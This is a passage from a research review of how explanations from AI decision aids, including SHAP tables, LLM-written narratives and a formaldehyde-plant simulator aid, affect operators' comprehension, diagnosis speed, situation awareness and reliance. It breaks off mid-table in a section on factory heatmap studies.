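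> The anomaly score has risen to 0.80, largely because the reactor overheated. This pushed up the pressure and reduced the flow of cooling water.

The prose still lists the readings in order of contribution, but the order now looks like a sequence of events. It also adds two causal claims. One happens to be true, since heat did raise the pressure. The other reverses cause and effect, and an operator who believed it would look for a fault in the reactor.

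*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) calls a text that only restates attributions a "description" and one that gives cause-effect relations between the inputs and the model's decision a "narrative". Those relations are still about the model, whereas the second cooling text also gives relations between the inputs themselves.

Language models do this readily because they are trained on a lot of text about the subjects the inputs describe. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) includes a story about a student predicted to fail mathematics. The input table lists poor health, and the story adds that this could be affecting the student's ability to focus. A sample text in *ContextualSHAP*, about a patient with suspected liver disease, suggests that alcohol may explain a high enzyme level, although the model's only inputs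 were blood tests, age and sex.

Software can catch some errors in such texts, but probably not false assumptions drawn from general knowledge. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a check in which a second language model extracts a story's statements so they can be compared with the SHAP table. The table has no entries for such assumptions, so the paper explores other measures for them, such as perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, but a false statement about a reactor can still have low perplexity.

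No published study appears to have tested prose versions of attribution values on control-room operators. The evidence comes from direct comparisons in lending, medicine and a few other fields, mostly with lay people.

### Loan decisions as stories

Martens and colleagues ran the only one of these comparisons that tested comprehension, and they found a large gain. They asked 68 lay people to imagine working at a bank and answer questions about a model that judged loan applicants. Each question came up twice, for different applicants, once with a SHAP chart and once with a story that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values. Three of the questions had right answers.

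| Question | Correct with story | Correct with SHAP chart | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the verdict? | 83.8% | 33.8% | Yes |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | Yes |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% | No |

The first question, where the gap was 50 points, suited the stories because the prompt told GPT-4 to cover only the most important features and end with a summary. People with a story could match one summary to another, while people with a chart had to compose their own. A chart limited to the same few features, with a one-line caption, might have done much better.

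The second result is harder to dismiss, but SHAP values don't strictly determine how the output will respond to a change. People may therefore have relied partly on common sense about loans, and the stories probably encouraged this.

A fourth question asked whether people would grant the loan themselves. They agreed with the model 44.1% of the time with either format, so understanding the model better did not make them more likely to agree with it.

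People took about a minute per question, and about six seconds (10.6%) longer with the stories, but 72% of them preferred the stories for speed.

Data scientists were less enthusiastic than lay people were. In separate surveys that collected only opinions, Martens and colleagues asked 66 lay people and 36 data scientists about the stories. Of the lay people, 80% felt more confident in their understanding and 88% felt they reached it faster. Only 39% and 44% of the data scientists, respectively, said the same about their own use. Six data scientists thought the stories mostly repeated the chart, and five objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

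The stories could also get simple facts wrong. In one printed example, a loan applicant lives in his own house, although the table above it lists the housing as rented. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would presumably make fewer such errors.

It is unclear which group operators would resemble, because they are experts in the plant but usually not in SHAP. They might need help with the numbers and still find a paragraph about their own reactor tedious.

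### The same numbers as a chart and as text

The loan stories left out the minor features, so they differed from the charts in content as well as form. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) varied content and form separately in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and ran the same experiment with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

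They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that resets one input at a time to a baseline value and records how much the output changes. In the cooling example, removing the temperature reading lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50, so temperature gets 0.30. Pressure gets 0.20 and flow 0.10. These values add up to 0.60, less than the 0.70 rise in the score, but each can be written as a plain sentence, such as "Without the high temperature reading, the score would be 0.50."

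SHAP values have no such translation, because each is an average over many combinations of inputs. The two sentences about the cooling fault avoid this problem by using the vague word "contributed". Rago and colleagues showed SHAP only as a chart because they could not see how to write a text that was readable and described the method accurately. All participants saw the SHAP chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences. The table gives participants' average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well they thought they understood each explanation.

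| Participants | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of format alone. Members of the public rated their understanding about one point higher for the text than for the chart with the same numbers, a significant difference. Medical students rated the two about equally. Neither group trusted one format significantly more than the other.

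Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension by asking people which of four definitions described the percentages they had just seen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The estimated success rates ranged from about 24% to 39%, and only the students with Occlusion-1 were reliably above chance. SHAP and Occlusion-1 did not differ significantly. The analysis combined the Occlusion-1 charts and texts, so it cannot show whether the text improved people's comprehension or only their feeling that they understood.

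Most of the same participants could identify the most important feature, even though they didn't know what its number meant. Among the public, 72% identified it correctly in at least three of four explanations, as did 86% of the students.

Putting the numbers into sentences can also make a strange result look ordinary. One sample text explains a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%. It says difficulty swallowing increases the risk by 30.8%, age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%, then lists three more items. The six figures total 108%, so a reader can't add them up to get the predicted risk. The arithmetic is correct, because when risk factors reinforce one another, removing any one of them removes much of the risk.

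### Feeling that one understands

Two other studies measured only perceived understanding. In *ContextualSHAP*, five lay people and two doctors used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate explanations of a model that predicts liver disease.

| Participants | SHAP chart | Chart with generic text | Chart with contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

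Seven people are too few to establish much. The second and third columns both include prose, but the software had more information for the contextual text, such as readable names for the inputs, descriptions of them and the purpose of the model. Some of the apparent benefit of prose may therefore come from good labels, which a table can have too. The doctors saw little difference between the two texts and preferred something short.

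Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger experiment with 128 people recruited online, none with a doctorate. Participants saw seven explanation displays, including SHAP charts and heatmaps, with and without a text generated by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. They rated their agreement with one statement about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were larger among people who seldom used explanation tools. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their gains were slightly larger than those of the whole group.

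Here too the text added new content: how to read the display, an example or analogy, and the practical use. The text for a circuit-board inspection model also mentioned that, in an earlier study, heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain why the model rejected this board.

Almost all of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that people may have understood more or only felt that they did, and without test questions they can't tell which. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, a much older model, produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that better writing by a better model made people feel they understood more.

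A placebo text, similar in length but with no useful information, would help here. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used one, but its readers were language models. They judged how far off a forecast of household energy use would be. Given SHAP values and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy, they were right 41.7% of the time. With a written explanation added, they were right 39.2% of the time, which was not a significant change. In the placebo experiment, adding text raised the readers' stated confidence regardless of its content. Language models can read a column of numbers without help, so they are poor stand-ins for people who can't. The experiment would be well worth repeating with operators.

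### Ordering blood

Doctors also changed their decisions more when a written interpretation accompanied the SHAP values. The measure was weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the decision aid recommends 6, and the surgeon settles on 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the surgeon kept the first estimate and 1 if the surgeon adopted the recommendation in full. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

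An operator can't move partway from a diagnosis of "pump" to one of "valve", so an experiment with operators would have to ask for a numerical answer, such as a probability. An operator who puts the chance of a pump trip at 40%, sees the aid's estimate of 92% and moves to 79% also has a weight of advice of 0.75.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports the experiment, which compared three formats for the aid's advice: the result only, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. For each format, they read six written cases and made decisions before and after seeing the advice. The order of the formats varied.

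| Weight of advice | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | about 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | No |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | Yes |
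| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |

Among faculty, the senior doctors, the SHAP values account for more of the increase than the interpretation does (0.23 against 0.16). Among residents, who are still in training, the interpretation accounts for more (0.14 against 0.08). Surgical departments showed little change, but they included only about 20 clinicians, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. These subgroups are small, and the differences between them may not replicate.

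Clinicians also found the system easier to use as the explanation grew, giving it scores of 60.3, 68.5 and 72.7 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of needless complexity stayed about the same, so the extra text does not seem to have been a burden, though they were not dealing with a list of alarms. None of these measures tests comprehension, so a clinician could have moved towards the advice without understanding the explanation.

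The third format added text to the SHAP values, and no group saw the text alone, so the experiment can't show that text works better than SHAP. It also can't isolate the effect of prose, because a clinical interpretation can include medical knowledge that is absent from the SHAP values. Some of the rise from 0.61 to 0.73 may come from getting more explanation of any kind.

Moving closer to the advice helps only when the advice is right. The surgeon's 0.75 would be the same if the patient had needed just 2 units. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) that written explanations made lay people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Those explanations did not come from SHAP values, so the finding is only indirect evidence about attribution values rewritten as prose.

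### What a causal chain would have to beat

No participant in these studies saw a causal chain traced through a physical system, so the results can't show whether one would help. They are still relevant to designing a test. Like the loan stories, the text about the tripped pump is short, uses ordinary names and leaves out minor details, and those features could explain part of any advantage it has over a SHAP chart.

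A fairer test would compare the causal text with the two-sentence description of the cooling table, keeping the length similar and the labels equally clear. The experimenter could then ask participants which reading raised the score most and what failed first. The description answers the first question and the causal text answers the second, so participants' overall results would depend mainly on the mix of questions. Someone would also have to check the description for implied causal claims, because otherwise the experiment might compare a correct causal explanation with an incorrect one.

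The description could also include a warning, such as "These figures show what the model reacted to, which may not be what failed first." In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the circuit-board text included a similar line, which explained that the heatmap showed where the model had found an anomaly but not why. Such a warning would be easy to try, but no one has tested whether it would stop operators from mistaking importance for cause, as many did in the flotation and pulp trial.

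## Accuracy and speed of diagnosis

An explanation is of little use if it leads the operator to the right diagnosis too late to act. Experiments on speed mostly record either time to diagnosis, measured from the start of the fault until the person names a cause, or time to first correct action, measured from the same point until the person does something that helps. In the cooling example, an operator working through a checklist might restart the pump after three minutes without realising that it had tripped, so a short time to first correct action doesn't prove that the operator diagnosed the fault.

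Neither time means much without the accuracy of the answers. Suppose operators with display A name a cause after 30 seconds and are right 60% of the time, while operators with display B take 60 seconds and are right 90% of the time. An operator who is wrong needs another five minutes to find the real cause. The average times to the right answer are then

$$\text{A: } 30 + 0.4 \times 300 = 150 \text{ s} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 60 + 0.1 \times 300 = 90 \text{ s}$$

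Display B is better, although operators answer twice as fast with display A. Averaging only the correct answers would hide this, because it leaves out the operators who did worst with each display.

Two other measures, mental workload and situation awareness, show the drawbacks of a fast answer. Mental workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening and what will follow. An operator who follows good advice without situation awareness may not know what to do when the advice stops. People can rate their own situation awareness afterwards, or an experimenter can ask them questions while they work. The questions are the better test, but an operator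 in an alarm flood hardly has time to answer them.

### The formaldehyde plant

The most relevant evidence on speed comes from a simulator study of a decision aid, which did not compare explanation formats. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It had 80 alarms, and the researchers deliberately included nuisance alarms. The 92 participants, with an average age of 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with some PhD candidates and professors. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then dealt with three faults, each in a session of 15 to 18 minutes.

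Each participant worked with one of four setups, with 23 people per setup.

| Setup | Alarm list | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms | All white | On paper | No |
| Prioritised alarms | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| AI aid | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everyone got the same three faults in the same order, from easy to hard:

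- **Pressure fault.** The automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the inflow of nitrogen by hand.
- **Nitrogen fault.** The main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so that the tank pressure would not drop too far.
- **Cooling fault.** A temperature controller in the heat-recovery section failed, the reactor began to overheat, and an alarm flood followed. Nobody could repair this from the control room. The operator had to call a supervisor, who sent someone out to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes were up.

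### What the aid displayed

The aid, described by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, used a dynamic influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with possible actions, the costs of their outcomes and a series of time steps added. The researchers built the diagram mainly from the physical equations of the process. The software predicted the plant's state minute by minute for the next ten minutes and recommended the actions with the best expected outcome.

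The software detected faults by looking for readings that contradicted one another. In the pressure fault, the automatic control was on, but hardly any nitrogen was flowing. This combination is rare unless the control valve has failed, so the software identified valve failure as the fault. It then recommended switching to manual control with a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), narrowed this range to 5.6. If the second program's figure fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

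The suggestion box showed the fault, its possible consequences and a shortened procedure with exact settings. This is much closer to a causal-chain explanation than to an attribution table, though it left out most of the steps between the fault and its consequences. The box could appear even before the first alarm, according to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024).

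The first diagnosis was not always right. In the nitrogen fault, the software identified the control valve as the problem, then changed the diagnosis to a failure of the main supply when the flow was still low after ten seconds. A quick reader would have seen the wrong explanation before the right one.

### Much faster on the easy faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared data from 21 people who had the aid with data from 21 who had only on-screen procedures. The times below are averages in seconds.

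| Fault | Measure | Without aid | With aid | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | First action | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Pressure | Setting the nitrogen flow | 339 | 259 | No |
| Nitrogen | First action | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Nitrogen | Switching to the backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Cooling | First action | 190 | 117 | No |

The first action was the first control step in the procedure, switching a system from automatic to manual. In the nitrogen fault, this step did not fix the problem, so the switch to the backup is the better measure of a correct action. With the aid, people switched to the backup nearly three and a half minutes sooner.

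Participants with the aid may not have diagnosed the fault much faster once they had a sign of it. Time was measured from the start of the fault, and participants without the aid generally had no warning until an alarm sounded, after which they still had to find the right procedure. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers asked many participants a first question around the sixth minute, but sometimes asked the aided group as early as the second because the suggestions came so early. Part of the gain in speed, and possibly most of it, came from this early warning. A plain message such as "nitrogen flow is abnormally low" at the same moment might have produced much of the same gain.

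In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), errors did not differ significantly between the aided group and the group with on-screen procedures in any of the three faults. The study counted an error when the operator failed to stabilise the tank pressure or, in the cooling fault, let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. In the pressure fault, nearly everyone succeeded with every setup, so the aid could improve only speed. In the nitrogen fault, the aid led to less severe consequences and fewer alarms, presumably because people corrected the problem before it spread.

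The experiment also gives direct evidence that speed is a poor measure of accuracy. Amazu and colleagues built models to predict errors from what participants did at the controls, and the time to the first action did not help predict who would fail. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but a plant that is getting out of control sets off more alarms, so this result is less informative than it sounds.

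### Little help in the alarm flood

The results for the cooling fault were very different. The aided group acknowledged more alarms than the group with on-screen procedures, but no other difference between the two groups was significant. Operators acknowledge an alarm by clicking to confirm they have seen it, so this is hardly an improvement in diagnosis.

One result may count against the aid. For the cooling fault, Mietkiewicz and colleagues list a "response time" of 788 seconds without the aid and 680 with it. Amazu and colleagues, analysing the same experiment, define response time in this fault as a survival time, meaning how long the operator kept things stable, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds. If both papers use the same measure, as the figures suggest, the aided group lost control 108 seconds sooner rather than responding faster. The difference was not quite significant, so it doesn't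 show that the aid did harm.

The estimated chances of success are also hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues calculated them with a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, which gave conflicting results for the flood.

| Setup | Nitrogen fault (Bayesian network) | Cooling fault (Bayesian network) | Cooling fault (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms | 87% | 52% | 38% |
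| On-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| AI aid | 91% | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network ranked prioritised alarms with paper procedures first in the flood and the AI aid third. In the logistic regression, each setup did better than the one before, so the AI aid came first. The Bayesian network is probably closer to what happened, because the regression treats the setup as a single number from 1 to 4, which builds in a steady trend from plain alarms to the AI aid whether or not the data have one.

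The Bayesian figures don't establish that the AI aid was worse than coloured alarms and a paper booklet. The researchers compared each setup only with the next one in the list, so they never tested those two against each other. With groups of 21 and 23 people, a gap as large as 52% against 31% would arise by chance about one time in six.

Prioritising the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced errors during the alarm flood. People whose alarms were coloured by priority made fewer errors than people with white alarms (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor stable for longer (p = 0.002). The comparison included 31 separate tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for how long the reactor stayed stable is the more convincing of the two. Both groups had about the same number of alarms, and the colours only showed which ones mattered, without AI or any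 explanation. A study of explanations should therefore give everyone prioritised alarms, as this one did when it tested the AI aid. Otherwise, researchers could credit an explanation with a benefit that a good alarm list would have provided.

### Why the aid stopped helping

The alarm flood is one possible reason, and observations from the sessions support it. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but Amazu and colleagues report that none did so exclusively. They felt they had to deal with the other alarms too. Some participants also did not notice the AI suggestion immediately, and others skipped steps in it.

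Many people in the aided group preferred the on-screen procedures. Those who tried to follow both the procedures and the aid's suggestion sometimes got confused because the two seemed to conflict, although the suggestion was meant to be a shorter version of the same steps. They then tended to stop using the aid. An operator with two sources of guidance has to compare them, which takes time even when they agree.

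However, the cooling fault differed from the others in several ways besides the number of alarms:

- The aid's initial advice was to control the cooling water by hand, which could not work in this scenario. Only after it failed did the software recommend calling the supervisor.
- Modelling the whole process was not feasible, so the researchers used a smaller model for this fault that left out much of the plant.
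- The recommended reactor setting kept changing. In the published example, the best control pattern goes up and down like a wave, so people had to return to the suggestion again and again.
- Everyone met this fault last, when they had the most practice but were probably also the most tired.

Any of these could have cancelled out the aid's benefit. Researchers would have to run the same fault with and without the alarm flood to find out whether the alarms were responsible.

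The uncertainty matters for the researchers' advice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the aid mainly when time pressure prevents operators from working through the normal procedures, but they found no benefit in the alarm flood, the situation with the most pressure. Amazu and colleagues recommend delaying suggestions so that operators think for themselves first. This might protect operators' understanding of the plant, but they would lose some of the head start that made diagnosis with the aid so fast in the easier faults.

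### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced workload, but their evidence is thin. The overall NASA workload score and five of its six ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration was significantly lower with the aid, which is a benefit but does not show that operators had capacity to spare. The aided group's average heart rate was also lower, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another) and came from just 31 people.

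Abbas and colleagues found that people in the aided group reported a higher task load during the alarm flood than during the critical alarms before it. These participants also strayed further from the recommended settings, opened more procedures and took longer to act. Abbas and colleagues suggest that precise recommendations become impractical when the situation gets too complex, and that the software should then either take over completely or leave the task to the operator.

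The two groups did not differ significantly when participants rated their own situation awareness, but the aided group did worse when the researchers asked questions during the task and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Mietkiewicz and colleagues think aided participants may have relied too heavily on the aid, while those who worked through the full procedures came to understand the situation better.

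Part of the gap could come from the questions, which were not the same for all groups. For the easier faults, Amazu and colleagues asked people without the aid which of two alarms they should check first, and later why the low-pressure alarm had gone off. The questions they list for the aided group, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why, are more about the display than the plant. The timing also differed, and the researchers who scored the answers could presumably see which setup each person had.

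The wording can't explain all of the results. After participants had acted, the researchers asked them what would now change in the system and why, and the aided group scored significantly lower on this question too. A person can enter 5.6 in the right box without knowing what the nitrogen is for, but predicting the effects of an action is a large part of situation awareness. This is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that the aid had a drawback.

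The question about why the alarm had gone off was the closest the experiment came to testing diagnosis. The researchers used "accuracy" to mean how close the operator's setting was to the value in the procedure, which measures control. Asking both groups the same question about the cause would have shown whether people with the aid knew what was wrong or only what to do.

### Separating the explanation from the instructions

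The formaldehyde experiments can't show whether the explanation itself helped. The suggestion box displayed the fault, its consequences and the procedure together, and no group got one without the others. People might have been just as fast if the box had displayed only "switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set it to 5.6". Testing this would take two more groups, one with the instructions alone and one with the explanation alone.

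Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, came closer to isolating the effect of explanations. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies using an AI agent's recommendations in two sessions, which were intended to differ only in whether the agent explained its recommendations. The researchers assigned each person to an agent with high, medium or low accuracy, and measured how many anomalies people diagnosed correctly and how long they took.

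| Measure | Higher with explanations? | Affected by the agent's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | Yes | No |
| Situation awareness | Yes | No |
| Confidence in the answer | Yes | Yes |

The agent's accuracy also affected mental workload. Explanations improved situation awareness in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, whereas the aid in the formaldehyde plant reduced it. This may be because the comparisons were different. In the formaldehyde plant, people without the aid had to work through the full procedures and learned something about the fault on the way. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, people without explanations still got the recommendations, so they could act without learning why. An explained recommendation may therefore be better for situation awareness than an unexplained one, but worse than doing the work oneself. The measures also differed,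 since Dutta and colleagues used a survey rating and the formaldehyde experiments found a drop only when researchers asked questions.

Explanations raised trust, but the agent's accuracy, which trust ought to depend on, had no significant effect on it. With only 30 people spread over three levels of accuracy, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, people trusted a poor agent about as much as a good one, even though they performed differently with each.

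None of this favours a particular format, because the comparison was between an explanation and none. An early result for attribution tables was less favourable. In 2019 experiments with SHAP for processing alerts, Weerts and colleagues found no significant gain in students' performance. Together, these findings don't show that explanations help with diagnosis but SHAP values don't, because the tasks, participants and advice differed too much. The lack of a significant gain also doesn't rule out a real one.

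### Nuclear control rooms

Designers have proposed aids for control rooms in nuclear power stations for many years, but most of the work that the formaldehyde researchers review either involved no operators or tested something other than an explanation.

The clearest gain in speed comes from an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Abbas and colleagues. Thirty-two graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, used an aid that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The aid cut both errors and decision time by 25% and raised accuracy by 18%. It compared the plant's symptoms with a database and filtered out irrelevant information, so the result supports narrowing operators' choices but does not show whether explaining a cause helps them. Hsieh and colleagues also did not measure situation awareness, the measure on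 which the formaldehyde aid did worst.

A more recent design, by Kang and Lee (2022), supports operators in the first minutes of an emergency. In scenario tests, it reduced the number of tasks by 95%. Having fewer tasks does not necessarily mean that a person will make a faster or better diagnosis, and Kang and Lee acknowledge that their system still needs rigorous verification.

The designs with the most causal content have been tested the least. Weidl and colleagues (2005) used Bayesian networks to find root causes in industrial processes, and Horvitz and Barry worked on displaying probabilities for urgent decisions. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that neither group tested the effect on people's performance, workload or situation awareness.

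### Reading time during a flood

No published study appears to have measured how long operators take to read either an attribution table or a causal-chain explanation during an alarm flood. Participants in the formaldehyde study wore eye trackers, and Abbas and colleagues found that those with the aid looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. This doesn't show how long they needed to understand the text, and the study had no attribution table for comparison.

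In the medical and lending studies that recorded times, the formats differed by roughly 5 to 15 seconds. None of those readers were handling alarms, so the figures are only a rough guide to control-room performance.

If these estimates are roughly right, the time it takes to read an explanation once matters less than when the explanation appears. In the formaldehyde plant, people with the aid started to act 170 to 200 seconds sooner in the two easier faults. A ten-second difference in reading time would hardly have changed that. A correct explanation that appears two minutes earlier is better, even if it is slower to read.

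Operators may have to reread an explanation each time it changes. The formaldehyde aid had a button that blinked whenever the suggestion changed. If a text that takes 12 seconds to read, like the one about the cooling pump, changed every 30 seconds and the operator read it in full each time, reading would take up 40% of the operator's time. At that rate a compact table might have an advantage, unless its rows kept changing places, as they can when a fault spreads. A causal text could reduce rereading by leaving the diagnosis in place and marking only what is new. In the cooling fault, the cause stayed the same while the recommended temperature changed, so an operator would have needed to reread only one number.

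## Whether explanations produce appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a decision aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Every decision aid is wrong sometimes, and an operator who follows wrong advice may make a process upset worse.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
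| **Operator rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while acceptance is the share of all advice that people follow. Either can be high when the advice is poor. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, trust did not correspond to the agent's accuracy. In the blood-product study, the weight of advice measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice but not whether they should have.

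Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an operator who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision. Two groups of operators get the same advice with different displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 4 | 12 |
| Total advice followed | 88 | 76 |
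| Right decisions | 72 + 4 = 76 | 68 + 12 = 80 |

Users accept more advice with display A than with display B, but they make worse decisions. With A, they follow 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so they hardly distinguish between the two. With B, they follow 85% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. The difference between the two percentages, 10 points for A and 45 for B, is a simple measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong.

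Even so, display B's users do no better than someone who follows all the advice blindly, who would also get 80 right. They catch 12 mistakes but reject 12 pieces of good advice. Display B can also lose to display A if the aid is accurate enough. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right and people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the displays are equally good when

$$0.90p + 0.20(1-p) = 0.85p + 0.60(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.40}{0.45} \approx 0.89$$

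When the aid is more than 89% accurate, display A leads to more correct decisions because there are few mistakes to catch. An aid might reach that accuracy on routine faults but fall well below it on unusual ones.

The assumption about rejected advice is also optimistic for a control room, because an operator who realises that the pump has not tripped still has to find out what did happen. If only half of those rejections led to the right diagnosis, operators would make 74 right decisions with either display.

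Nobody appears to have compared how the two formats affect operators' reliance, either. The evidence comes from a maintenance simulation with students, visual inspection in a factory, medicine, and online tasks with lay people.

### The maintenance experiment

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) reports the experiment closest to plant work. The participants were 24 chemical-engineering students, ten of whom had worked in process operations. A decision aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The students could accept the estimate or give their own.

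Each student completed 48 trials in four blocks of 12. One block had no explanation, one had feature weights (attributions for five sensor values), one had decision rules (if-then statements with thresholds), and one had both weights and rules. No block included a causal-chain explanation or an alarm flood.

The aid was wrong in eight trials. In four, it used a sensor value that the imaginary company's best practice excluded. In the other four, it gave too much weight to an unreliable value close to its threshold. Feature weights should make such mistakes easier to spot, because the excluded sensor or the excessive weight appears on the screen.

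The explanations made no significant difference to correct rejection of wrong estimates (p = 0.83), correct use of right ones (p = 0.12) or response time (p = 0.53). Trust and workload did not change significantly either.

The experiment was a weak test of whether explanations help students reject wrong estimates, because each block contained only two. With 24 students, that gave 48 chances to reject a wrong estimate per display. If students rejected half of them without an explanation, the rate would have had to reach about 77% with one for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming all the answers were independent. The odds of a correct rejection were 1.43 times as high with feature weights as without an explanation, which could be a modest benefit or chance. Correct use also increased with feature weights, though the increase fell just short of significance (p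 = 0.07).

The students' training may matter more than the sample size. They had learned to work out the answer themselves by reading five sensor values, looking up the probabilities and averaging them. Someone who does this on every trial hardly needs an explanation. An operator in an alarm flood can't redo the aid's calculation, so an explanation would have to replace most of the checking, and the experiment didn't test that.

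Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, reviewed 46 experiments that disclosed information about how an automated system worked and found little evidence that disclosure generally improves performance. The review had not yet assessed study quality or publication bias. Of the experiments, 38 measured trust and only 30 measured how well people did the task. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* likewise describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether feature-based explanations improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance.

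Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023) ran a related experiment on normative and contrastive explanations for reliability maintenance. According to the University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* page, their project began because researchers do not agree on which explanations help users, if any do. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one answer over another, such as why the fault is a tripped pump rather than a faulty sensor. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people naturally look for this kind of explanation. Improving operators' decision-making skills should help them in the long run, but it is not the same as getting them to reject a wrong diagnosis on the spot.

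### Heatmaps that people could check by eye

Attributions worked much better in a Siemens electronics factory. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) gave factory workers 35 minutes each to inspect 200 product images. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heatmap, a type of attribution that highlights the areas of the image behind the score. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without heatmaps.

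The table converts the published rates of overruling wrong advice into rates of following it.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
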